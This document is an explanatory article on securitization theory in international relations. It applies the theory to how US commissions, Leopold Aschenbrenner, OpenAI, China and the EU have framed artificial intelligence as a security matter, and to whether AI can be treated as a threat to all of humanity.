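# Securitization theory, riskification and artificial intelligence

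## What does it mean to say that an issue has been securitized?

Securitization theory is a framework in international relations for explaining the political process by which an issue becomes a matter of security. Somebody with authority declares that a thing people value will not survive without drastic action, others accept the claim, and governments then take measures that normal politics would not have allowed. (The financial practice of the same name, in which banks bundle loans into tradable assets, is unrelated.) Researchers have applied the theory mainly to migration, religion, the environment and health, according to Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*. A smaller and newer literature applies it to artificial intelligence.

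Securitization theory dates from the last years of the Cold War, when security scholars were arguing over what their field should cover. Some wanted to study only the use of military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and environmental damage. Ole Wæver, then at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, thought both sides had neglected to ask what makes any of these things a *security* problem. His 1989 working paper, *Security, the Speech Act*, attacked two common assumptions, that security threats exist as such before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. His *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) warned those who wanted a wider concept that if "security" covers everything people need or want, it covers the whole of politics and means nothing in particular.

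His colleague Barry Buzan had meanwhile worked out how insecurity arises in the military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde combined the two lines of work in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), still the theory's standard text. Other scholars call this group the Copenhagen School.

### Saying "security" as an act

The philosopher John L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, helps to create a marriage rather than report one. Promises, bets and bequests work the same way. It is useful to ask whether such a speech act worked and what it changed, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is true.

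Wæver put "security" in this class. A head of government who says that a development threatens national security may be describing it accurately, but is also moving it into a category where states traditionally use every means they have, and claiming a "special right" to use them. This is why Wæver says that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so".

Wæver did not think that words were enough to securitize an issue. The speaker also needs the means to block whatever the speech calls a threat. His main example was communist Eastern Europe, where rulers could describe almost any contact with the West as a danger to the survival of the system. They had a repressive apparatus to back up the claim and, in the last resort, an ally with tanks. The act stopped working in 1989, after years of economic failure had worn away the elites' belief in their own story. Nobody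 at the top wanted to issue the call to order, and the regimes collapsed from the centre. Rulers raise the stakes when they declare an issue a matter of survival, and Wæver had written earlier that year that the chance of failure is part of what the act means.

### The parts of the model

The 1998 book turned this idea into a model with named parts, which are easiest to see in an example. *Translations of Security* (2022), which Wæver co-wrote with Berling, Gad and others, opens with one. On 11 March 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, told the country on live television that the coronavirus threatened its citizens, its healthcare system and its welfare state, and announced an immediate two-week lockdown.

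Frederiksen was the *securitizing actor*, the person or body that declares something existentially threatened. Such actors need not hold high office; the 1998 book also lists bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. Frederiksen's declaration was a *securitizing move*, a term that also covers attempts that fail. The citizens, the healthcare system and the welfare state were the *referent objects*, the things in need of protection. (Newcomers often mistakenly apply this term to the threat, which here was the virus.) The Danish public was the *audience*, the people whose acceptance the actor needs. The lockdown was an *extraordinary measure*, an action outside the normal rules of politics that the actor justifies by pointing to the threat.

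The model of a single actor making a single speech is a simplification, and the theory's co-founder evidently came to think so too. At the event Berling and colleagues describe, the health minister, the head of the national police, a doctor and a senior diplomat stood at lecterns beside the prime minister, each with a different kind of authority. Agencies, companies and households then had to work out what the message meant for them.

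Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a scale. A *non-politicized* issue is one that the state leaves alone and nobody debates as a public question. A *politicized* issue is part of ordinary public policy. Governments make decisions about it, spend money on it, weigh it against other aims, and face opponents who can say no. An issue is *securitized* when an actor has presented it as an existential threat and gained room to act outside normal procedure. An issue's place on the scale depends on how a society handles it, not on how much harm it does.

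*Desecuritization* is the reverse process, which returns an issue to ordinary political bargaining. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) defines it as moving an issue out of the sphere of security. Wæver's example was the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, when Western politicians tried to reassure the Eastern regimes so that they would have fewer excuses for calling social change a threat.

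The founders of securitization theory generally preferred issues to stay in, or return to, ordinary politics. Wæver's slogan was "Less security, more politics!" Emergencies shorten debate and let whoever is in charge choose the means. The resulting measures can be excessive and escape the control of courts and parliaments, a danger that Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) puts at the centre of the school's work. Others think the founders exaggerated the harm, and some have tried to set out when a real threat would justify securitization.

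### What helps a claim to succeed

A securitizing move is only an attempt to securitize an issue. The 1998 book describes three kinds of "facilitating conditions" that make acceptance more likely but do not guarantee it.

A well-formed security claim has a plot that contains an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. Without a point of no return, there is still time to deal with the issue through normal procedures. If the claim offers no way out, it only predicts disaster, and the audience has nothing to authorize. The Covid-19 speeches that Baele and Thomson collect follow this pattern closely. Boris Johnson, for example, called the virus so dangerous that only extreme measures would do, while promising that the country would beat it.

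The audience also has to regard the speaker as having the authority to judge the danger, through office, expertise or some other recognized standing. Wæver's 1995 chapter is stricter on this than the later book. The chapter describes security as something that elites articulate "in an institutional voice", which would leave little room for a campaigner or a scientist without government backing.

The features of the threat also affect how easily it can be securitized. Tanks on a border or openly hostile statements are easier to present as a danger to survival than a slow change in the soil, because people already associate them with danger. Buzan argued that military threats dominated for so long because they arrive quickly and provoke outrage at unfair play. Environmental damage usually does neither. Nobody intends it, and Wæver therefore doubted that security language suits it at all, since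 the field of security developed around conflicts in which one side tries to impose its will on another.

### The power plant and the missile

Gideon Futerman illustrates the point about harm with a toy example. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the pollution kills an average of ten of B's citizens a year. Hardly anyone would expect B to bomb the plant, and the idea sounds insane. But if A instead fired a missile into B and killed five people, serious people would discuss bombing the launch site.

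The missile killed five people. At ten deaths a year, the plant would kill a hundred over ten years, twenty times as many. If the number of deaths decided what counts as security, B would treat the plant as a greater security threat than the missile.

The two harms fit the conditions above differently. The missile is sudden and deliberate, it violates B's territory, and B already understands what a missile means through its army, its law and a long tradition. The plant's victims die one at a time of illnesses that also have other causes, and B would normally respond with diplomacy, legal action or a demand for compensation. B's president could still describe the smoke as the poisoning of a people by its neighbour, give a date after which the damage will be irreversible, and demand that the plant close, by force if necessary. It would be harder to persuade people of this threat, but the theory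 allows the plant to be securitized in this way.

B might reasonably fear the missile more than the plant even if it considered only expected deaths, because a missile is evidence that more may follow, whereas next year's deaths from the plant are fairly predictable. The example does not rule this out. It shows that the death toll so far does not determine which harm a society treats as a security matter, but not that facts are irrelevant or that a government could turn any nuisance into an emergency just by calling it one.

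### Is acceptance enough, or must someone break the rules?

The 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gives more than one answer to the question of when a securitization has succeeded. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, compares the passages. On page 26, a securitization has three components: an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between political units that come from breaking free of rules. On page 25, however, the book does not require anyone to adopt an emergency measure. The threat has to be argued and to resonate enough for such measures to become legitimate. On page 31, the audience decides whether the securitization has succeeded.

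Part of the trouble goes back to Austin's distinction between what a speaker does *in* saying something (promising, warning) and what the speaker brings about *by* saying it (persuading, frightening). Wæver's early version puts security in the first group, treating the utterance itself as the act. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", points out that the 1998 account belongs in the second, because an actor argues and an audience then becomes convinced. Stritzel (2007) likewise finds unresolved tensions between the two ideas. A researcher could establish a securitization by reading speeches on the early version, but on the later one speeches show only that somebody attempted it.

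Acceptance is also hard to observe. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) complain in *'Securitization' revisited* that nobody has said how to measure "resonance", and the theory's founders barely define who the audience is.

Floyd suggests a charitable reading in which the book describes three stages. The speech alone is a securitizing move, acceptance by the audience makes the issue securitized, and extraordinary measures make the securitization successful. She rejects the last requirement because democracies often answer threats with measures that existing law permits. She also argues that if security is what people make of it, scholars should not tell officials that their security policy does not qualify. On her test, a securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone under the actor's instruction changes behaviour, and the actor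 justifies the change by that same threat. No audience has to approve, and the threat need not be existential. Mark Salter, whose proposal Floyd also discusses, instead requires both audience acceptance and new or emergency powers for the executive.

The tests differ most on undramatic cases. For example, a minister might warn of a grave threat and then redirect inspectors and money to deal with it, using only the ministry's existing powers.

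| Test of success | If the public is convinced | If the public is not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| The audience accepts the threat | Success | Failure |
| Somebody breaks the normal rules | Failure | Failure |
| The audience accepts, and the executive gains new powers | Failure | Failure |
| Officials change what they do and cite the threat | Success | Success |

Floyd's test is the easiest to apply, since it needs only a speech, an action and a stated reason. But it also counts a great deal of ordinary government as securitization. A ministry that recalls contaminated baby food and cites the danger to infants meets all three conditions. Wæver had already made a version of this complaint against another critic, Jef Huysmans, asking how an analyst can recognize security without the distinctive form of emergency and exception. Olaf Corry's answer is to call many of the undramatic cases riskification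 instead. The *Symposium introduction* to a later theory of just securitization returns to the stricter idea where the moral stakes are highest, concentrating on measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable.

A definition of securitization that requires rules to be broken must also specify what counts as breaking them. Floyd counts a measure as exceptional if it requires new laws or new emergency powers that only the threat makes permissible, or if a state uses its existing security apparatus on a problem that apparatus has not handled before. This is a much lower bar than martial law, and more realistic, since few democratic governments suspend the law outright.

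### Three meanings of "the securitization of AI"

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) defines the securitization of AI as framing the technology as a security issue that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify the danger. E-International Relations, a publisher of teaching material, recommends asking of any security claim who is to be protected and from what. Asking this about AI distinguishes three claims that often go by the same name.

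The most literal claim is that AI itself is the threat, because the systems might escape control or do more damage than a society can absorb. The referent object may be a state, a social order or humanity. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, treats narratives of existential and systemic risk from AI as securitizing moves that attract political attention and regulatory resources. An audience that accepts such a claim has reason to support limits on the technology, including its own country's.

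Another claim is that a rival's lead in AI is the threat. Here the danger comes from a foreign government or company, the referent object is usually the nation, and AI is a prize that the nation must not lose. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied twenty-five US texts from government agencies, technical organizations and the media, and found that one of the two dominant ways of talking about AI focused on threats and stressed concrete adversaries. Treating a rival's lead as the threat leads to faster development at home and obstacles for the rival, such as controls on the export of advanced chips.

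The phrase can also mean that AI is a tool against other threats, such as hackers, smugglers or enemy armies. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how British policy has come to treat AI as a means of strengthening cybersecurity. The subtitle of QOSHE's *The Chicken or the Egg* contrasts this "AI-fication of security" with the securitization of AI itself. The Copenhagen model fits this usage least well, because a police force can buy software without anyone declaring an emergency.

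Wæver's point about wills suggests that audiences should accept the claim about a rival most readily. A competing state has intentions, and audiences are familiar with the idea of one country trying to dominate another. A hazardous technology looks more like pollution, which has no intentions, unless speakers describe the machine itself as an adversary with its own aims.

A politician who says that AI "is a matter of national security" could be making any of the three claims, or all of them at once, and the claims lead to conflicting policies. Fear of the systems is a reason to slow a country's own laboratories down, while fear of a rival is a reason to speed them up. Evidence for one claim is therefore poor evidence for another. For example, a ban on selling chips to a rival shows that a government worries about the rival, but not necessarily about what the chips will run.

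## How have governments and companies presented AI as a matter of national security?

When governments and companies call AI a matter of national security, they usually mean that a rival country might get ahead. American commissions, an influential essayist and AI companies have all made this claim, mostly about China. China's leaders also fear falling behind, and they worry about what a chatbot might tell Chinese citizens. The European Union has made security arguments less prominently, through market rules and industrial subsidies.

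### Four American claims

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* came out in 2021. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) followed in November. In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. In the terms of securitization theory, their claims have these parts:

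| Securitizing actor | Referent object | Threat | Measures demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | American technological predominance | China overtakes the United States in AI within a decade | $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026, a technology council under the vice president, more chip factories at home |
| Aschenbrenner | The "free world", led by the United States | China reaches superintelligence first, perhaps by stealing it | Secure laboratories, computing clusters on American soil, a government-led project |
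| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | American leadership in AI and in the world | China displaces the United States as the leading power | A programme modelled on the Manhattan Project |
| OpenAI | American-led, democratic AI | The Chinese Communist Party overtakes the United States by 2030 | Relief from state AI laws, freer use of copyrighted material, faster permits, possible bans on Chinese models |

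All four present a rival's progress as the main threat and call for the United States to build faster. These prominent examples are not a representative sample. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, for instance, found that US policy texts from 2023 to 2025 centred on risk in fields such as employment and finance.

Schmidt's commission was unusually open about whom it wanted to persuade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and his vice chair, former deputy secretary of defence Robert Work, wrote of "a duty to convince the leaders in the U.S. government". They also refused to accept "abstract criticism of industrial policy" or worries about the deficit as reasons to hold back. This is close to the classic securitizing move, since they wanted the danger to override objections that would normally count. But their precedent was President Eisenhower's interstate highways,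 which went through Congress as ordinary legislation. Congress could also approve the $40 billion they wanted for AI research, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, in the usual way.

The threat was less clearly existential, because the United States could fall to second place in AI and still exist. But the commissioners said that technological "predominance" was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and predominance ends when a rival catches up. A speaker who makes leadership the referent object can therefore present almost any success by a rival as a threat to the survival of that leadership.

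The commission also feared AI in the hands of hackers, propagandists and enemy forces. It again recommended using more AI in response, because human operators could not keep up with attacks at machine speed. It considered a global ban on autonomous weapons neither feasible nor in the American interest, although it wanted Russia and China to join the United States in promising that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted AI systems to be reliable partly so that more of them would be adopted. If AI does not work as designed, the commissioners argued, military leaders will not adopt it and Congress will not fund it.

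### Aschenbrenner's sentence

Aschenbrenner argued that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win."

Superintelligence did not exist when he wrote, so he was asking readers to treat a forecast as a security matter. A critic in Lawfare replied in August 2024 that his expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 depended on several leaps of faith. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at every mental task. Two years of rapid progress have weakened that objection, but an accurate forecast of the technology would not settle what a country should do about it.

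The word "is" makes Aschenbrenner's sentence look like a description, but under Wæver's theory it was an attempt to make superintelligence a matter of national security. In that theory, an issue is a security matter because people with authority treat it as one. Later in the same essay, Aschenbrenner calls AGI an existential challenge to American national security and adds, "It's time to start treating it as such." If Washington still had to start, then superintelligence was not yet a matter of national security in Wæver's sense.

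Treating AI as "a matter of national security" would take the technology out of the hands of private companies. In a companion essay, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the core researchers to move to a secure site, where they would face constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. These would be extraordinary measures by almost any test. The word "national" also narrows the referent object, the thing to be protected, to one country, although Aschenbrenner writes elsewhere about the self-destruction of humanity.

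The sentence is weakest where "and" suggests that the second claim follows from the first, which it does not. The United States has long treated biological weapons as a national security matter, yet it gave up its own offensive programme in 1969. Someone could also accept that superintelligence is a security matter and conclude that a race endangers every state and that governments should therefore deter each other from racing.

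Aschenbrenner supplies the missing argument elsewhere. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours. He also thinks an arms control treaty would be unstable, because a country that cheated for a few months might gain permanent dominance. If both claims are right, coming second is very dangerous and an agreement not to race would be hard to keep.

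The last words, "the United States must win", provide the way out that a securitizing move needs. "Must" rules out weighing winning against other aims, and "win" implies that the race has an end. The sentence lacks only a point of no return, which Aschenbrenner provides in another passage. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that the failure to protect AGI research would be "irreversible soon", because key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

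Aschenbrenner also addresses the danger from the AI systems themselves. He argues that a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at a critical moment to make its systems safe, while a two-month lead would not. The need for caution thus becomes a reason to move faster. This argument works only if the lead lasts, but he expects China to make an all-out effort once its leaders see what is at stake, and an openly declared American race would help show them.

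Aschenbrenner held no public office, so on Wæver's stricter early view he could not securitize anything by himself. He did have the authority of a former insider. He also had a financial interest, since according to Lawfare he was raising money for an investment fund built around the same thesis. In *The Project* he says his main claim, that a government project is coming whether people like it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive". Gideon Futerman disputes this, arguing that such descriptions help bring about the world they describe. The essay also repeatedly uses prescriptive language such as "must" and "we will need".

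### A Manhattan Project for AI

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, and all twelve members voted for the report. The timing does not show that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the commission.

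The name recalls the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but the proposal was closer to defence procurement. The commissioners wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the existing system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The government would have used powers it already had on a technology that private companies were developing. Under Rita Floyd's definition, using an existing security apparatus can be an exceptional measure if the state applies it to a new kind of problem, though a stricter definition would treat a priority rating as routine administration.

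The report's introduction barely explains why AGI should come first. It describes China's military pressure, subsidies and support for Russia at length, but mentions AI only in a list of industries that Beijing wants to dominate. Much of the claim's force seems to come from Congress having already accepted that China was a threat. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners a few months later, it noted broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little intention to regulate AI.

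### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited the public to suggest priorities for its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. According to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, the plan was meant to ensure that burdensome requirements "do not hamper private sector AI innovation", so the invitation already presented regulation as a possible obstacle.

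OpenAI's response warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan*. In MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025), the company says that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI then asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of "overly burdensome state laws". It also asked the government to consider banning Chinese models, to speed up infrastructure permits, and to apply to AI the doctrine of fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission.

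In Wæver's account, a government that invokes security claims a special right for itself, whereas here a company, OpenAI, asked the government for special treatment. Several of its requests would have benefited OpenAI even if China had no AI industry, since copyright holders were already suing it and each of the fifty states could write its own rules. OpenAI may still have believed its warning, but a company's claim that regulating it endangers the nation is poor evidence of how serious the danger is.

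Concern about China appeared in nearly every submission that Just Security compared, although many of the proposals were ordinary policy. For example, Google wanted faster visas for skilled workers, and Anthropic wanted the White House to track how AI affected jobs and the tax base. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had extended the argument to the power grid, calling electricity a "strategic asset" that supports national security.

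OpenAI and Aschenbrenner describe almost the same threat but draw opposite conclusions about the government's role. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence is too important to leave to start-ups and wants the government in charge, while OpenAI wanted the government to help companies but otherwise leave them alone. The founders of securitization theory worried mainly about governments using emergencies to escape the rules, whereas in OpenAI's version companies would escape them.

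*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up oversight fails even on security grounds. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gets only a brief lead. OpenAI used the same narrowing gap as a reason to go faster. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a lead of a few months matters, which is the main disagreement between Abiri and Aschenbrenner. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research he cites for this concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

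American officials used similar but often less dramatic language. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes the statement that America "is, and must remain, the global leader in AI technology". Like Aschenbrenner's sentence, this moves from "is" to "must", but it mentions no enemy, deadline or catastrophe, so taken alone it is a statement of ambition. Vice President J. D. Vance went further in Paris in February 2025. As Abiri recounts, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

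Such arguments did not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would lose the race to China without it, but the moratorium did not become law.

### China: falling behind and losing control

In China, the main securitizing actor is the central government. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The referent objects are the country's technological standing and the security of the regime. Beijing's portrayal of the threat draws on long-standing anxiety about technological backwardness and newer tensions with other great powers. The government mainly wants its audience to contribute investment, research and local projects.

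China's national AI plan of 2017 shows how much effort such a campaign can mobilize. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and competed for companies with subsidies. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Security language may not explain all of this, since the state was already creating more than two hundred venture capital funds a year, and some mayors may have built research parks because money was available.

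Zeng thinks the approach could also damage the industry it is supposed to help. An inward-looking, nationalistic turn might seriously harm Chinese AI companies and China's hopes of leading the field, probably because foreign partners, suppliers and ideas start to look like risks once AI becomes a question of national survival. The effects since 2021 are hard to judge. In early 2025 DeepSeek put Chinese models at the global frontier, which suggests that any harm to technical progress was limited. American chip controls had also pushed China towards self-reliance, so not all of the inward turn comes from Beijing's rhetoric.

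According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), ChatGPT's success in late 2022 further alarmed Chinese leaders because it showed that China was losing ground to the United States and because the chatbot threatened the Party's control over ideas. China tried both to catch up, which required fewer restrictions on Chinese developers, and to protect the regime, which required tighter control over what their models could say.

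The fear of falling behind seems to have mattered more at first. Singer and Sheehan describe how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023. The draft required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars published suggestions for softening the draft, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the changes.

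Singer and Sheehan find that since 2017, China's leaders have loosened control over AI when they thought the country was technologically weak and tightened it when they felt strong. Regime security alone does not easily explain this pattern. If fear for the regime drove the controls, they should have been tightest just after ChatGPT appeared. Instead, the leadership seems to impose ideological control when it thinks China's technological position is strong enough to allow it.

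According to Zeng, DeepSeek's success made Americans anxious in turn, and OpenAI then cited DeepSeek as evidence that the United States had to move faster. Zeng calls this a security dilemma, a situation in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. It also helps to explain why each side keeps finding new evidence that its rival is a threat, since it treats the rival's response as proof.

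### Does the theory fit a one-party state?

The early version of securitization theory fits China fairly well, because Wæver's main early example was communist Eastern Europe. It is harder to say whether the 1998 version also fits. That version includes an audience that leaders must convince before breaking the normal rules, which can make it look like a theory of democratic persuasion. The Chinese Communist Party does not need the public's permission to break those rules.

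Zeng's account suggests that it can, if the audience has a different role. The Party can order a provincial government to support AI, but it cannot easily order officials to be inventive or companies to take good risks, so it needs their cooperation more than their consent. Some scholars and companies also pushed back successfully over the 2023 rules. But they were bargaining over the measures, so their success is weak evidence of whether they accepted the claim that there was a threat. It is even weaker evidence of whether the general public accepted it, because the public has few safe ways to disagree.

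Bartley argues that the Party's securitization of strategic technologies is strengthening control from the top in China, so that local governments and private companies face growing pressure to follow national security goals. In Bartley's view, this leaves less room for the negotiation among ministries, provinces and firms that many scholars used to believe shaped Chinese policy. If this is right, security language in China may partly replace persuasion.

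"Extraordinary measures" are harder to identify in China. During the technology crackdown that began in 2020, Chinese authorities stopped Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. These actions would look like emergency government in many democracies, but in China they were one phase of economic policy. AI controls of similar severity would therefore not by themselves show that anyone had securitized the technology.

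The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a researcher cannot find securitizing moves in Chinese texts just by searching for it. An official who uses the word may be talking about a faulty product or an enemy of the state. In the Chinese policy texts that *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* examined, the word most closely associated with *anquan* was "stability", which fits Zeng's emphasis on the regime.

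### The European Union: security through market rules

Scholars already knew that governments use regulation to pursue security, for example by making companies protect their networks. In *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation*, Daniel Mügge (2023) argues that security concerns are also entering areas of regulation that used to be mainly about commerce, a change he describes as "more security in regulation".

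He asked whether the military uses of AI matter so much that the EU's coming AI law should regulate the whole technology with them in mind, and whether the EU should give up some of its own approach for the sake of its security alliance with the United States. In 2023 he considered the dispute undecided.

Europe has no single speaker like Schmidt or Aschenbrenner, and some of the pressure came from outside the EU's institutions. In 2023 CEPA, a think tank in Washington, called for more security in European technology policy, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise of China. It warned that European and American efforts at "digital sovereignty" threatened cooperation between the two.

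The clearest support for Mügge in later EU policy comes from outside AI regulation. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) examines the EU's Chips Act, its rules on foreign subsidies, its law on critical raw materials and its scheme for large joint industrial projects. The European Commission was the securitizing actor and the single market was the referent object. The Commission presented state intervention as a way to protect the market, although EU law traditionally treats such intervention as a market distortion. This helped win over businesses that might have objected. But the legal changes were more limited than the security language, because money was short and member states disagreed. Chips matter a great deal for AI, but these measures concern supply and subsidies, not how companies may use AI.

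The AI Act gives Mügge less support. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* found that "safety" appeared most distinctively with "health" in the EU texts it analysed, and that their main concern was certifying AI systems as products, which is closer to how medical devices and machinery are discussed than to how defence is.

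In *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution*, Chander and Gürses (2024) see a European commitment to securitization, but they mean digital projects that serve the armed forces and the police, where AI is a tool of security rather than a threat.

The strongest recent pressure on European AI rules may come from economic competition. Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025), in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, report that regulators in several parts of the world softened their positions after 2024, which they attribute to both competitive pressure and security narratives. The Commission's AI plan of April 2025 was meant to make the EU a global leader in the technology. US demands had also changed by then. Mügge had asked whether Europe would adapt its rules for the sake of the alliance, but in Paris in February 2025 Vance urged governments to have fewer rules.

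## Can AI be treated as a threat to all humanity instead of to one nation?

American commissions, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Chinese government have mostly treated AI as a matter of national security. People who say that AI endangers everyone face a harder task, because humanity lacks the army, budget and defense laws that a president can use when calling on a nation to defend itself. These people must therefore persuade states to act, including states that regard each other as the main danger.

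### Security above the level of the state

Securitization theory at first concentrated on what its founders call the middle level of world politics, where states and other large political groups face one another. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain that they had expected most security claims to arise there because political groups can easily present each other as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for claims on behalf of individuals or the whole world. But they suspected that they had missed something above the middle level, and introduced the term *macrosecuritization* for security claims on that larger scale.

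A macrosecuritization also organizes smaller security claims beneath it. During the Cold War, for example, many governments presented their local enemies as agents of communism or imperialism, and the superpowers sometimes restrained local rivalries that interfered with their own.

Each side in the Cold War was mainly defending its own part of the world against the other, rather than protecting humanity, while claiming that its way of life would be good for everybody. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the "free world" follows the same pattern. A claim made on behalf of all humanity has to be about a danger that the rivals share.

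States and civilizations work better than humanity as referent objects. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, following Buzan and Wæver, suggest that this is because a state or civilization has a clearly defined "other", which strengthens its members' shared identity. Humanity has no other group to compare itself with. AI may be a partial exception if speakers present the machine as the adversary, but a future machine is still a vaguer opponent than an existing rival state.

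### Sears's ten cases

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. He finished his dissertation on the subject, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, shortly before his death in March 2023. In a summary reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the great powers decide between them whether a claim that something threatens humanity succeeds, because no world body has both the authority to declare such a threat and the means to act on it.

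According to Sears, two kinds of security claim compete for the great powers' attention. "Humanity securitization" presents the danger as common to all. Its remedy, as *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) describes it, is mutual restraint and resilience. "National securitization" presents a rival's possible actions as the danger, so its remedy is to be stronger than the rival. When national securitization wins, the great powers fear their rivals more than the shared danger, and the macrosecuritization fails.

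Sears examined ten attempts to have something treated as a threat to all humanity. The four that succeeded at least in part concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause. The six that failed concerned international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and artificial intelligence. He studied three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

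Atomic energy fits his explanation best. Some physicists who had worked on the bomb argued that it endangered everyone, and in 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. But the United States already had the bomb and wanted to keep it until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union would not promise to stop building its own until the Americans gave theirs up. Both governments could agree that the bomb was a danger to humanity and still distrust each other's terms.

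Sears names three conditions that help to decide whether the claim of a threat to humanity or to a nation prevails: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the power and interests of the domestic groups making security claims, and what political leaders believe about the threat. For example, a fast-rising challenger or a defence industry that profits from rivalry between states should make national securitization more likely.

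### How much can ten cases show?

Ten cases are few, and they are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons or atomic energy and two concern the climate, so the ten cover about six separate problems. If the same two superpowers and the same weapon account for all four nuclear results, those results are closer to one observation than to four.

A larger difficulty comes from how Sears defines failure. In his definition, a macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. Because Sears defines failure by outcome, he does not distinguish between a claim that nobody believed and one that everybody believed but found too expensive to act on.

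It also creates a risk of circular reasoning. If a researcher concludes that the claim about humanity won whenever the great powers cooperated, and that the national claim won whenever they competed, no outcome could disprove the theory. To test it, the researcher would have to establish what leaders believed from cabinet papers and speeches written before the outcome. Sears's three conditions help because at least one of them, the distribution of power, can be measured without knowing the outcome.

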